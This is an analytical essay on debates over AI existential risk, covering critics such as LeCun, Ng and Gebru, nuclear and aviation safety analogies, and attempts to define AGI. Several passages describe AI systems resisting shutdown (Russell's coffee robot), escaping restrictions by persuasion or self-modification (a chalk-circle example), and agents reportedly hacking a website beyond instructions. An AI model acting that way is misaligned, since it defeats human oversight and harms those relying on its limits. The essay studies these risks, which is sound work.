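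It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle and don't extend it to safety measures in general. Sterilising a scalpel doesn't make scalpels more dangerous over time. Checklists may have helped airlines move to larger aircraft, whose crashes kill more people, but almost everyone thinks mass air travel is worth it.

One reply is that safety might improve fast enough to prevent the failure altogether. The paper argues that this is doubtful, because every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, and because near-perfect control is much harder than destruction. Another reply is to limit the damage when a failure comes. According to the paper, this can help in ordinary cases, such as developing an antiviral against a known virus, but would face the same difficulties in a catastrophe.

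The weakest part of the argument is its focus on the first failure. A climber who falls from four feet may get up and start again. Likewise, if companies keep building more powerful systems after a small disaster, leaving out the safety measures adds the small disaster without preventing the large one. The philosophers give an example in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack much bigger, but is obviously right. They reply that an early AI disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a later one, and they agree that this makes the overall effect complicated.

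Whether safety work backfires therefore depends partly on how people would respond to an early disaster and partly on the kind of work. Research that makes a system reliable enough to sell may attract investment and speed up development of the next, more dangerous system, as the philosophers suggest. A plan for shutting down a misbehaving system seems less likely to have that effect, unless it makes companies more willing to take risks.

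Airbags also caused unintended harm, but investigators could discover it by studying individual crashes. If some AI safety work were raising the risk of extinction, researchers would have no comparable record from which to discover it in time.

### Pascal's mugging

If an enormous loss can make up for a tiny probability, someone can exploit this by inventing an enormous loss. In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger offers to save a thousand lives by magic in exchange for the philosopher Blaise Pascal's wallet. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in a quadrillion and refuses. The stranger then raises the offer to a quintillion lives. The expected benefit is now a thousand lives, so someone who strictly maximizes expected benefit would hand over the wallet. However small a probability Pascal chooses, the stranger can name a number of lives large enough to outweigh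 it.

Price accepts that the objection has some force, because "big bang, low bar" without limits could forbid almost anything if somebody claimed the bang would be big enough. In practice, he suggests considering the expertise of the people giving the warning. He adds that the problem doesn't arise for AI at present, because the claimed probabilities are very far from tiny.

He is right about the probability of a catastrophe, since a 0.4% or 10% chance of extinction is too high to count as a Pascal's mugging. But the rule uses the reduction in probability that a particular payment buys, which can be extremely small. Shulman and Thornley mention $20 million in National Science Foundation grants for AI safety research. At $11.8 million per life, the grants break even if they cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 200 million.

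People do act on probabilities nearly that small. A ten-mile drive in the United States has roughly a 1 in 9 million chance of involving a death, and wearing a seat belt still makes sense. That estimate is based on tens of thousands of deaths a year, and the effect of seat belts is well established. But nobody could distinguish a grant that cuts the risk from AI by 1 in 200 million from one that does nothing or raises the risk by the same amount. A funder might approve the grant anyway because any tiny chance seems like enough. That reasoning is much like Pascal's in the "Pascal's mugging" thought experiment, where he hands over his wallet for a tiny chance of a huge reward.

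A better approach is to judge the field as a whole. Whether $10 billion of work over a decade could remove 0.2% or 1.6% of the risk is still a matter of judgement, but people can discuss it fairly easily by asking what the researchers would do with the money and which failures it might prevent. They can then credit a single grant with its share of the reduction.

The Pascal's mugging objection applies in full if the calculation includes everyone who might ever live. Suppose the future could hold ten thousand trillion people. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion would then save 10 million expected lives, and almost any sacrifice would seem justified. Shulman and Thornley count only people alive now or soon, which limits the number of lives at stake, so a small enough probability can make a project not worth funding.

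### Does it distract from present harms?

Safety work also has a downside if it takes attention away from harm that AI is already doing. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. It argued that talk of extinction helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation, and that it lets a narrow group of executives dominate the debate.

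Swoboda and colleagues examined this charge and found it largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. Politicians also kept working on present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. One co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development, so the group isn't neutral. They concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, cleaning biased material out of training data may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

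Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how news about existential risk from AI affects public opinion. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

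Reading about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the charge of distraction were right, the same people should have become less concerned about present harms. The results were:

| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
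| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The capability result comes from the first experiment, and the other two come from the second. Only the fall of 0.42 in perceived impact fits the charge. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it didn't reappear in the larger third experiment. People in that experiment also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

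This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people forget about deepfakes or job losses. It is weaker evidence about governments, because ministers have to divide limited time between bills, while people answering a survey can give every danger a high score. The experiments also measured opinions straight after a single short exposure, whereas *Nature*'s editors were worried about the effect of years of coverage on laws and investment.

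Warnings of extinction may not hold enough public attention to crowd out other concerns. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that such warnings have failed to produce lasting public pressure. They found that concern about AI rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI, so they have a practical interest in which messages work. In effect, they advise people worried about extinction to talk more about present harms.

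## Can a system be studied before it exists?

Spending on AI safety is worthwhile only if researchers can learn something useful about systems that nobody has built. In 2015 the computer scientist Michael Littman called it futile to study AGI safety seriously without an understanding of AGI. He saw nothing wrong with raising awareness or thinking through possibilities, but he compared designing specific safeguards against AGI to trying "to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes the remark to rebut it.

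Littman draws the opposite conclusion from the airbag comparison. The engineers who developed airbags could study crashes in existing cars, but Littman thought there was no AGI yet to study.

### Turbojets before the jet age

LeCun makes the same objection with jet engines. In June 2023, while still at Meta, he was dismissing fears for humanity's survival (Kahn, 2023, *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'*). According to NDTV's *Meta Scientist Yann LeCun Dismisses AI Threat To Humanity*, he said that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, since nobody had invented either. Engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable, and he expected the same of AI. A slide quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* gives the date as 1920 instead.

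LeCun gave a fuller version of this argument later in 2023, in an interview published as TIME's *Yann LeCun*. He said that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a jet engine to explode, but designing one that doesn't explode takes expertise in mechanical engineering and thermodynamics, and decades of fine-tuning. This is a better argument than saying that AGI is far away. An engine's safety depends mostly on details, such as which blade cracks at which temperature, and those details don't exist until someone has a design. Safety work done earlier may be too general to use, or may suit a machine that nobody ends up building. In October 2023 LeCun extended the argument to policy. Gizmodo's *Meta's Chief AI Guy Says Don't Regulate Us* reports that he said regulating AI now would be like regulating jet airlines before their invention.

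LeCun has since left Meta to start a company, AMI Labs, but he still thinks the design is missing. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika 2026), he has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every field, but he thinks this will take a few conceptual breakthroughs rather than scaling up existing systems. In May 2026 he said that AI is not "qualitatively different" from earlier technological revolutions, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). According to a Korean news report, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박 2026), he told journalists in Seoul on 12 October that developing AI under proper safety standards is safer than building a jet.

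That last claim fits badly with the turbojet argument, because if nobody can judge the safety of a machine without a design, nobody can say it will be safer than a jet. LeCun also told TIME that he had thought for years about how to make such systems safe by building in objectives they cannot violate. His approach may be right, but it is an example of studying a system's safety before the system exists.

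The jet engine is also a less helpful example than it looks. Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930, so a design existed in the year LeCun picked. Engineers also knew something about how it might fail. Power stations had been running steam turbines for decades, and some wheels had cracked because they vibrated at certain speeds. In 1924 Wilfred Campbell of General Electric published a way to chart which speeds to avoid, and jet-engine designers still use Campbell diagrams.

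Other dangers appeared only when the engine ran. During Whittle's first tests, in April 1937, the engine raced out of control even with the fuel valve shut, because fuel had leaked and collected inside it. An adviser in 1930 could have warned him about vibrating wheels, but probably not about the leaked fuel.

### Overpopulation on Mars

In March 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, Ng said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also cite him as thinking that the future is too uncertain for such concerns to mean much.

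By June 2023 his objection had changed. In *Existential Risk?*, written a week after the one-sentence statement on extinction, he said he struggled to see how AI could cause extinction. But he respected some of the people who had signed the statement, felt he should keep an open mind, and planned to talk to people who could explain the danger to him. A good explanation of how AI could cause extinction could remove this doubt, even if AGI were still a long way off.

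Stuart Russell replies to the Mars comparison that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies are spending huge sums to make AI more capable. In his version of the comparison, humanity is planning to move to Mars without considering what anyone will breathe, drink or eat there.

A danger that is decades away may still need work now if preparing for it takes as long. Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, agreed with LeCun in an earlier exchange that any danger was probably decades away. If a danger is forty years away and a remedy takes ten, people can wait thirty years before starting, but if the remedy takes fifty, they are already late. Airbags took almost thirty years to go from a federal proposal to a requirement. Research done too early can be wasted, though, and later researchers will have better tools and know more about the design. The Mars comparison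 is therefore a reasonable argument for delaying work that depends on details of the design, but a poor one for delaying work that takes decades.

### Claims that nobody can test

In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the fear of extinction from AI unscientific. He asked what the testable hypothesis was, what would prove it false, and how anyone would know that danger was close.

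A prediction that AI will kill everyone someday does fail this test, because every year without a catastrophe is compatible with it. The prediction that AI will never kill everyone has a similar problem, since only extinction could refute it.

Scientists can often make progress on a claim about a future system by testing the assumptions behind it. The runaway scenario depends, for example, on the assumptions that a system trained towards one goal can end up pursuing another, and that a system with a goal will resist attempts to switch it off. Researchers can test these assumptions on current models in situations where they could prove false, although the results may not apply to much stronger models.

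Andreessen's demand for a warning sign is reasonable. Someone who can't name any observation that would lower their estimate of the risk gives others little reason to trust it. Sceptics have the same obligation. LeCun's view can be tested, because he expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to correct its faults. A sudden jump in ability would be evidence against his view.

### Failures that leave someone to learn from them

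People can refine a design through use only if some of them survive its failures. TIME's editors added a note to LeCun's interview saying that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error that made aviation safe.

The Comet, the first jet airliner to enter service, shows how this learning works. Two Comets broke up in flight in January and April 1954, killing 56 people. Investigators put the body of another Comet in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside it to imitate repeated flights, until the metal split near a corner of an opening in the cabin. They concluded that repeated pressure had weakened the metal, and aircraft designers learned to allow for it. The investigators needed wreckage, a spare aircraft and time to ground the others.

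Suppose a technology fails once in 100 uses at first, and engineers learn enough from each failure to halve the rate. After ten failures, the rate is about 1 in 100,000. But if the first failure kills everyone, no one is left to make the first improvement, so all of the safety has to come from work done beforehand.

LeCun replies that people would not take such a gamble. He told TIME that nobody in 1960 would have put a thousand people in the first transatlantic jet and sent it across the ocean without a test. He expects engineers to find the faults of superintelligence in weaker systems. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued similarly in 2019 that AI will probably fail in smaller ways before it fails in ways that could cause extinction, and that people will presumably learn from the smaller failures. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, who quote Shah, reply that nobody knows how fast AI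 will improve or how it will fail.

According to Koçak and colleagues, LeCun is optimistic because he thinks breakthroughs will spread quickly through the industry, so no one will keep a decisive lead. He also expects defences to appear, as they have for past technologies. For instance, a personal AI assistant could block manipulative messages from other AI systems, much as a spam filter blocks junk email. Yampolskiy replies that people can recover from a cyberattack and improve their defences, but they would get no second chance after extinction. The history of countermeasures comes entirely from disasters that people survived, so it is weak evidence about extinction.

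Some small failures have already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, without anyone telling them to. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun considers such incidents "totally preventable". He blames leaky and "horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained the agents.

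If he is right, this was the kind of survivable failure that engineers learn from. But it also weakens his comparison with jets, because a leading company ran powerful agents without the careful engineering his argument relies on. Smaller failures make a later system safer only if people respond to them and the larger failures are similar.

### What holds for a whole class of machines

Researchers can sometimes establish facts about every machine of a certain kind before choosing a design. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out that the efficiency of any heat engine has a limit that depends only on the temperatures between which it works. In modern terms:

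highest possible efficiency = 1 − (cold temperature / hot temperature)

Carnot's limit on the efficiency of a heat engine depends only on the temperatures at which the engine takes in and gives off heat, both measured from absolute zero. Carnot knew only steam engines, but his limit also applies to the turbojet, which didn't exist for another century.

People who worry about AI offer arguments of the same form. Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. The same reasoning would apply to most goals and to any machine good at choosing actions to reach them.

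Russell's coffee argument is less secure than Carnot's result, which follows from well-tested physical laws. Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* describes Garfinkel's worry that most arguments for an accidental AI catastrophe depend on vague ideas such as "general intelligence" and on toy thought experiments like Russell's. He doubts that these are strong evidence. The coffee example shows that a certain kind of machine would have a reason to resist being switched off, but not that developers will build such a machine or that it could resist successfully.

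LeCun also argues from general properties. He told TIME that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. Orangutans are clever, he said, but have no such desire because they aren't social animals. If orangutans are evidence about future AI, then people can reason about systems that don't exist yet. Russell could accept everything LeCun says about orangutans, because the robot in his example resists being switched off only so that it can deliver the coffee.

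### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, before anyone had built an atomic bomb, physicists met in Berkeley under Robert Oppenheimer to work out how one might function. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse together. Fusion would release more heat, which might make more nitrogen fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely, and others at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the bomb, kept checking.

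The best-known written version is a Los Alamos report by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. It is dated August 1946, a year after the first test, so its figures show how physicists handled the problem but not exactly what they knew that day.

They compared the energy that hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose. When nitrogen is that hot, its electrons move freely and give off radiation as they pass the nuclei, and the radiation carries energy away. The physicists calculated a safety factor:

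safety factor = energy lost per second / energy gained per second

If the safety factor is above 1, the air cools and the fire dies out. They knew little about how readily nitrogen fuses, so they assumed it was far more reactive than they had reason to expect. Even then, the factor's lowest value was about 1.6, at roughly 100 billion degrees, about a thousand times hotter than the inside of a fission bomb. Heating enough air to that temperature would have taken a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, well over a hundred times the size of the one dropped on Nagasaki. At that size, the electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light, which would raise the safety factor further.

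A safety factor does not measure the probability of disaster. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime project, would have stopped it if the chance of disaster had been above about three in a million. Bethe later rejected the story, because the physicists had found that ignition could not happen and had never calculated the odds. Their conclusion could still have been wrong. According to the 1946 report, more work was highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

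The bomb designers' mistake over Castle Bravo in 1954 shows that such doubts were reasonable. But the predicted yield for Bravo was a best estimate, whereas the atmospheric calculation was an upper limit that assumed the worst about nitrogen. That made it much less sensitive to what the physicists didn't know, though they could still have overlooked an entire process.

### Fault trees for a meltdown

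By the early 1970s, American companies were running dozens of large nuclear power reactors, and none of their cores had melted. There had been meltdowns in a few experimental and demonstration reactors, but these were too different from the large reactors to be usefully counted with them. The US government therefore asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the risk another way. His team examined one plant in Virginia and another in Pennsylvania in detail, and published the *Reactor Safety Study* in 1975.

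The team listed the events that could start an accident, then used fault trees to estimate how likely each safety system was to fail. A fault tree starts with a failure and works backwards to its possible causes. In an invented plant, suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and the core melts unless emergency cooling starts. The cooling fails if both of its pumps fail or if its power supply fails. Each pump fails once in 100 attempts, and the power supply once in 10,000. Engineers multiply the probabilities when all the parts must fail, and add them when any one failure is enough. (Adding is a close approximation when the probabilities are small.)

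both pumps fail = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

cooling fails = 0.0001 + 0.0001 = 0.0002

core melts = 0.001 × 0.0002 = 0.0000002 per year, or 1 in 5 million

Engineers repeat this for every route to a meltdown and add the results to get the total for the plant. They can do this without seeing a core melt, because pumps and valves fail often enough for people to count the failures.

However, the calculation is correct only if the pumps fail independently. If one in ten pump failures has a cause that disables both, such as a flood or a maintenance error, both will fail about once in 900 attempts instead of once in 10,000, and the risk of a meltdown by this route rises about sixfold. A single fire disabled several emergency cooling systems at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975, although they were supposed to back one another up. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks had started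 the fire, which burned through the systems' cables. Operators kept the core cool by other means.

Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The study's summary gave the average yearly chance of death as 1 in 4,000 from motor vehicles and 1 in 5 billion from accidents at 100 nuclear plants, although the nuclear figure left out cancer deaths that would occur years later.

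In 1978 a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It approved of fault trees but criticised how the team had used them. The data were often thin, and the team had struggled to allow for human error and for causes that disable several systems at once. When the team didn't know how closely failures were linked, it sometimes took the geometric mean of the two extremes. For the invented pumps, the extremes are 0.0001 if the failures are independent and 0.01 if the pumps always fail together. The geometric mean is 0.001, but there is no evidence that the true probability is 0.001.

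The panel could not tell whether the team's probabilities were too high or too low, but it concluded that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty. It also thought the summary described the study poorly and that people had misused the summary in arguments about nuclear power. The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

That March, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor lost cooling water. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water, and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, but little radioactive material escaped, and researchers found no clear effect on public health.

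By then, American power reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years. At the team's central estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in that time was about 2%. At the team's upper limit of 3 in 10,000, it was about 11%. One accident can't show that the central estimate was wrong, but it fits the panel's view that the uncertainty was larger than the team had admitted.

The study was much better at predicting how an accident would happen. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe, but Rasmussen's team found more of the risk in small leaks, routine disturbances and operator mistakes. A small leak made worse by operators is roughly what happened at Three Mile Island.

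People could also have learned from an earlier, smaller accident. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a similar reactor, and the operators also cut back the water. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve after about twenty minutes, so the core was unharmed. Nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

### What AI researchers lack

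Rasmussen's team could examine working reactors and lacked only a record of meltdowns. Teller asked whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere when nobody had yet built one. The calculation of that risk is therefore the more direct counterexample to the claim that nobody can study a system before it exists.

The physicists did not need a finished design because the same physical laws applied to any bomb. The air would lose energy in the same ways no matter how a bomb heated it. No comparable law limits what a superintelligent system would try to do or shows whether people could stop it.

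Rasmussen's team could estimate the risk of a meltdown without data on past meltdowns because it had drawings of the plants and failure records for the parts. Developers train today's leading AI systems on large amounts of data, rather than assembling them from parts with known functions, and then have to find out how the systems behave. Koçak and colleagues find that much of the dispute over existential risk comes from disagreement about whether developers can anticipate what AI will do or whether its abilities and failures go beyond human foresight. A fault tree for an AI system is useful only to the extent that developers can anticipate what the system will do. Carlsmith's six-step estimate multiplies probabilities as a fault tree does, but the probabilities are his own judgements rather than figures from failure records.

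LeCun is therefore right that nobody can calculate the risk from superintelligence the way engineers calculate the risk from a reactor, or certify a safeguard for a system with no design. But the lack of a design is also a reason to doubt confident claims that such a system will be safe. Before the first nuclear test, the fact that no bomb had ever ignited the atmosphere offered little reassurance. Physicists got better reassurance by working out what ignition would require.

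When such a calculation is impossible, researchers can still look for ways a system might fail. Rasmussen's team had drawings and failure records, yet it identified the likely kinds of accident better than it estimated their probability. Early work on AI will probably be more useful for finding possible failures than for estimating the probability of extinction.

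## Can a risk be assessed when the system is poorly defined?

LeCun objects that AGI has no design. Even with a design, an engineer couldn't judge whether a machine was safe without knowing what it was for, where people would use it and what could go wrong. Safety engineers answer those questions before estimating any probability. Some critics of AGI argue that nobody can answer them for a machine meant to do everything.

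### What engineers ask about an airbag

An airbag has a narrow function. It should inflate within a few hundredths of a second in a serious frontal crash and stay folded the rest of the time. Its maker also specifies the conditions in which it must work, such as the temperature range and the size of the person in front of it.

Engineers then list the hazards, which in safety engineering are conditions that can lead to harm, such as an airbag going off on a clear road. (The annual hazard used earlier to compare extinction with road deaths is instead a probability.) In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf (2023) explains that engineers assess the risk from a hazard by judging how likely the hazard is and how severe its effects would be.

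The car industry's standard for electronic safety systems, ISO 26262, grades hazards by how badly they could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where they matter, and how well the driver could cope. An airbag that fires by mistake at motorway speed can kill, could do so on almost any journey, and gives the driver little chance to keep control, so it usually gets the strictest grade. The target for that grade is that random hardware faults cause the hazard less than once in 100 million hours. A car driven 400 hours a year would take 250,000 years to reach that total.

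Leaving out one operating condition can make an assessment wrong. The Japanese supplier Takata made airbags with a propellant that slowly broke down in hot, humid climates. After years in places like Florida, some of the airbags burst and sprayed metal at the driver. They killed more than two dozen people in the United States, and carmakers there recalled about 67 million of them. The crash test that left out children had a similar gap. In both cases, investigators could identify the missing condition and test for it afterwards because everyone agreed on what an airbag should do.

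Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people, which he took to be the everyday risk that people already accept (Khlaaf and West, 2025, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*). An American's yearly risk of dying on the road is roughly the same.

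A 3% chance of extinction by 2100 works out to 1 in 2,400 a year, about four times that limit. The superforecasters' 0.4%, or 1 in 18,500 a year, is below it. However, Starr's limit covers the risk to one person, and engineers treat the chance of an accident that kills many people at once as a separate question.

### A system for every purpose

Makers of self-driving cars state an "operational design domain", the conditions in which a car should drive properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in heavy rain. General-purpose AI models have no such domain. People use the same model to write poems, check contracts and control other software, and Khlaaf concludes that the number of uses makes assessing the model as a whole "intractable".

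She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for that kind of aircraft and have no procedure for certifying a generic vehicle. She proposes assessing an AI model separately for each intended use. She lists 17 areas of use, from journalism to defence, and eight roles people can have, such as the user, the person the system makes a decision about, and the person who labels the training data. That gives 136 combinations, without counting the ways an attacker might get in or the groups that might suffer most.

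Risk can still be hard to assess when a system's use is narrowly defined. Engineers can measure how often pumps and valves fail at random, but ordinary software fails because of mistakes in its design, so they rely on strict methods of writing and checking it. Khlaaf argues that many of these methods don't carry over to machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

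Still, a hospital could assess a system that takes notes during appointments. It could restrict which records the system can open, list the mistakes that would hurt a patient, and have a doctor check the notes. This approach helps less with the runaway scenario, where the danger is that the system gets past its restrictions. Khlaaf's framework includes examining how a system might leave its safe limits, but a list of intended uses won't cover what the system does after that.

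### AGI as a system without a job

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres use the same engineering principle against AGI itself. In the abstract of their 2024 paper, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, they argue that engineers can evaluate systems with specific applications by standard principles, but that nobody can properly test "undefined systems like 'AGI'" for safety. Much of the paper traces the pursuit of AGI to a group of movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism, and through them to eugenics, but the argument about testing doesn't depend on that history.

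Definitions of AGI differ in what they measure as well as in how strict they are. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Globaia, retelling the paper, contrasts several definitions, including "a universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment". A system could do most paid office work and still be useless in most environments, so a test for one definition wouldn't work for the other.

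Academic writing on existential risk is often no clearer. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers and found that many define the dangerous kind of AI by consciousness, self-awareness or moral feeling. One of the papers predicts that AI will develop motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality, which no engineer could test for. But the main argument that an AI system could run out of control doesn't depend on awareness. Russell's coffee robot resists being switched off without being aware of anything.

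Gebru and Torres conclude that companies shouldn't try to build AGI, not that society can ignore it until someone defines it. Jaiswal (2025), summarizing the paper, quotes their advice to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead. Regulators treat aircraft this way. A manufacturer must show what its aircraft is for and how it behaves before it can carry passengers, and nobody has to prove first that it will crash. So the premise that AGI is undefined, which some people cite to delay safety rules, is at least as good a reason to make them stricter.

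However, Gebru and Torres would object to the usual case for work on existential risk, because they think talk of extinction lets companies present themselves as guardians of humanity while avoiding responsibility for harm they already cause.

One weakness in Gebru and Torres's argument is that it treats AGI as a single undefined thing. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of how people talk about AGI, makes this criticism of sceptics in general and cites them among its examples. If definitions of AGI conflict, some may be testable even though others aren't.

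### Superintelligence and the single scale

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who object to using extinction forecasts in policy, also reject the idea of superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call it "incoherent as usually conceptualized". Like Pinker, they doubt that anyone can rank people and machines on a single scale of intelligence. They think the important question is how much power a system has to change the world around it.

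Dropping the word "superintelligence" doesn't remove the danger, because a system that controlled enough weapons or infrastructure could do enormous damage however intelligent it was. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep that control, but this is a prediction about what people will do, and it could be wrong even if the term is muddled. They don't treat the muddle as proof of safety, and they want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI and make society more resilient to catastrophes.

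Narayanan and Kapoor also point out a difficulty in replacing the vague terms with exact ones. Forecasters need milestones narrow enough that everyone can agree whether they have been reached. The forecasting site Metaculus, for example, defined "human-machine intelligence parity" by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, and its users gave a 95% chance of reaching it by 2040. They think passing exams is such poor evidence of professional ability that we can learn little about AI's effects from the forecast.

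### A score for AGI

The best-known recent attempt at a measurable definition is *A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025 by Dan Hendrycks and many co-authors. They include Bengio and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of exaggerated claims about AI. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the range and skill of a well-educated adult in cognitive tasks. It measures this using ten broad abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, memory and vision, from a theory that psychologists developed from human test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, so a system that matches the adult on all ten scores 100%.

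GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Companies have released much stronger models since, so these scores are more useful for seeing how the measure works than for judging how close AGI is.

The total depends on how one combines the ten abilities. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), by Fares Fourati, objects that a simple average lets strength in one ability make up for failure in another. Fourati's alternative penalises weak abilities and gives GPT-5 about 24%. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together, would give it zero because one of the scores is zero. The ten abilities also may not be the right ones for a machine. Psychologists grouped them according to which skills tend to go together in people, and those skills may not go together in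 AI.

A single well-educated adult can't wipe out humanity, so a score of 100% wouldn't by itself mean that a system could. That would depend on how many copies were running, how fast they worked and what they could control, which the score doesn't measure. A system that scored only 60% could still be extremely dangerous in one field, such as biology. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that researchers should replace AGI with more specific goals, and the same advice seems sensible for people who study AGI's risks.

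### "Invisible to science"

Clear definitions might not be enough to assess the risk. In *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson avoided defining AGI by assuming an AI that can pursue a goal with unlimited power. They then asked what kind of mathematical model could show whether such an AI would kill everyone.

They start from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, an AI that has to maximise the number of smiling people might do best by filling the solar system with microscopic pictures of smiles. Their "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" is the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction. The claim is weak in that it leaves open how much power an AI would need and whether anyone could build one that powerful. The usual argument for it starts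 like the runaway story, with an AI that gathers resources for a goal that is slightly wrong because ideas such as happiness or being alive are hard to define exactly. Almost anything can serve as a resource, so the AI has a reason to take its surroundings apart, and enough of this would kill the people who depend on them. On this argument, restrictions wouldn't stop a sufficiently powerful AI, because the world offers too many ways around them.

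Kovarik and his co-authors illustrate the last point with a robot that has to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade a person to act for it, build a second robot from its own parts, rub out the chalk, or do something its designers hadn't thought of.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that limited data and imperfect training guarantee that a system will depart from even a perfectly specified goal. But the departure can be small and harmless, so the argument for existential risk still depends on its other steps.

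To evaluate an argument, a model doesn't have to be accurate in every detail, but it has to contain whatever the argument is about. Suppose someone says that a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves. A model with a stationary Moon can't test that, however precise it is about the rocket. By the same reasoning, Kovarik and his co-authors work out what a model of the extinction argument must contain:

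| What the model needs | An example that falls short |
|---|---|
| Human concerns that aren't simply labelled for the AI | A game with two buttons, "help" and "harm" |
| Surroundings that the AI can change or take apart | A virtual conference venue full of fixed objects |
| An outcome that represents human extinction | A boat-racing game |
| At least one of the four ways around restrictions | A model of the Earth built in Minecraft |
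| A real attempt to represent the thing in question | Chess, as a model of a medieval war |

A rigorous proof also requires a model simple enough for a team of outstanding experts to find a nearly perfect strategy for each goal and prove that it is nearly perfect. Researchers have solved one form of two-player poker in this sense, but players in that game cannot dismantle their surroundings for resources. The real world has every feature in the first column of the table, but nobody can solve it. Every feature that makes a model more relevant also seems to make it harder to analyse, so there may be no model that is both relevant and solvable.

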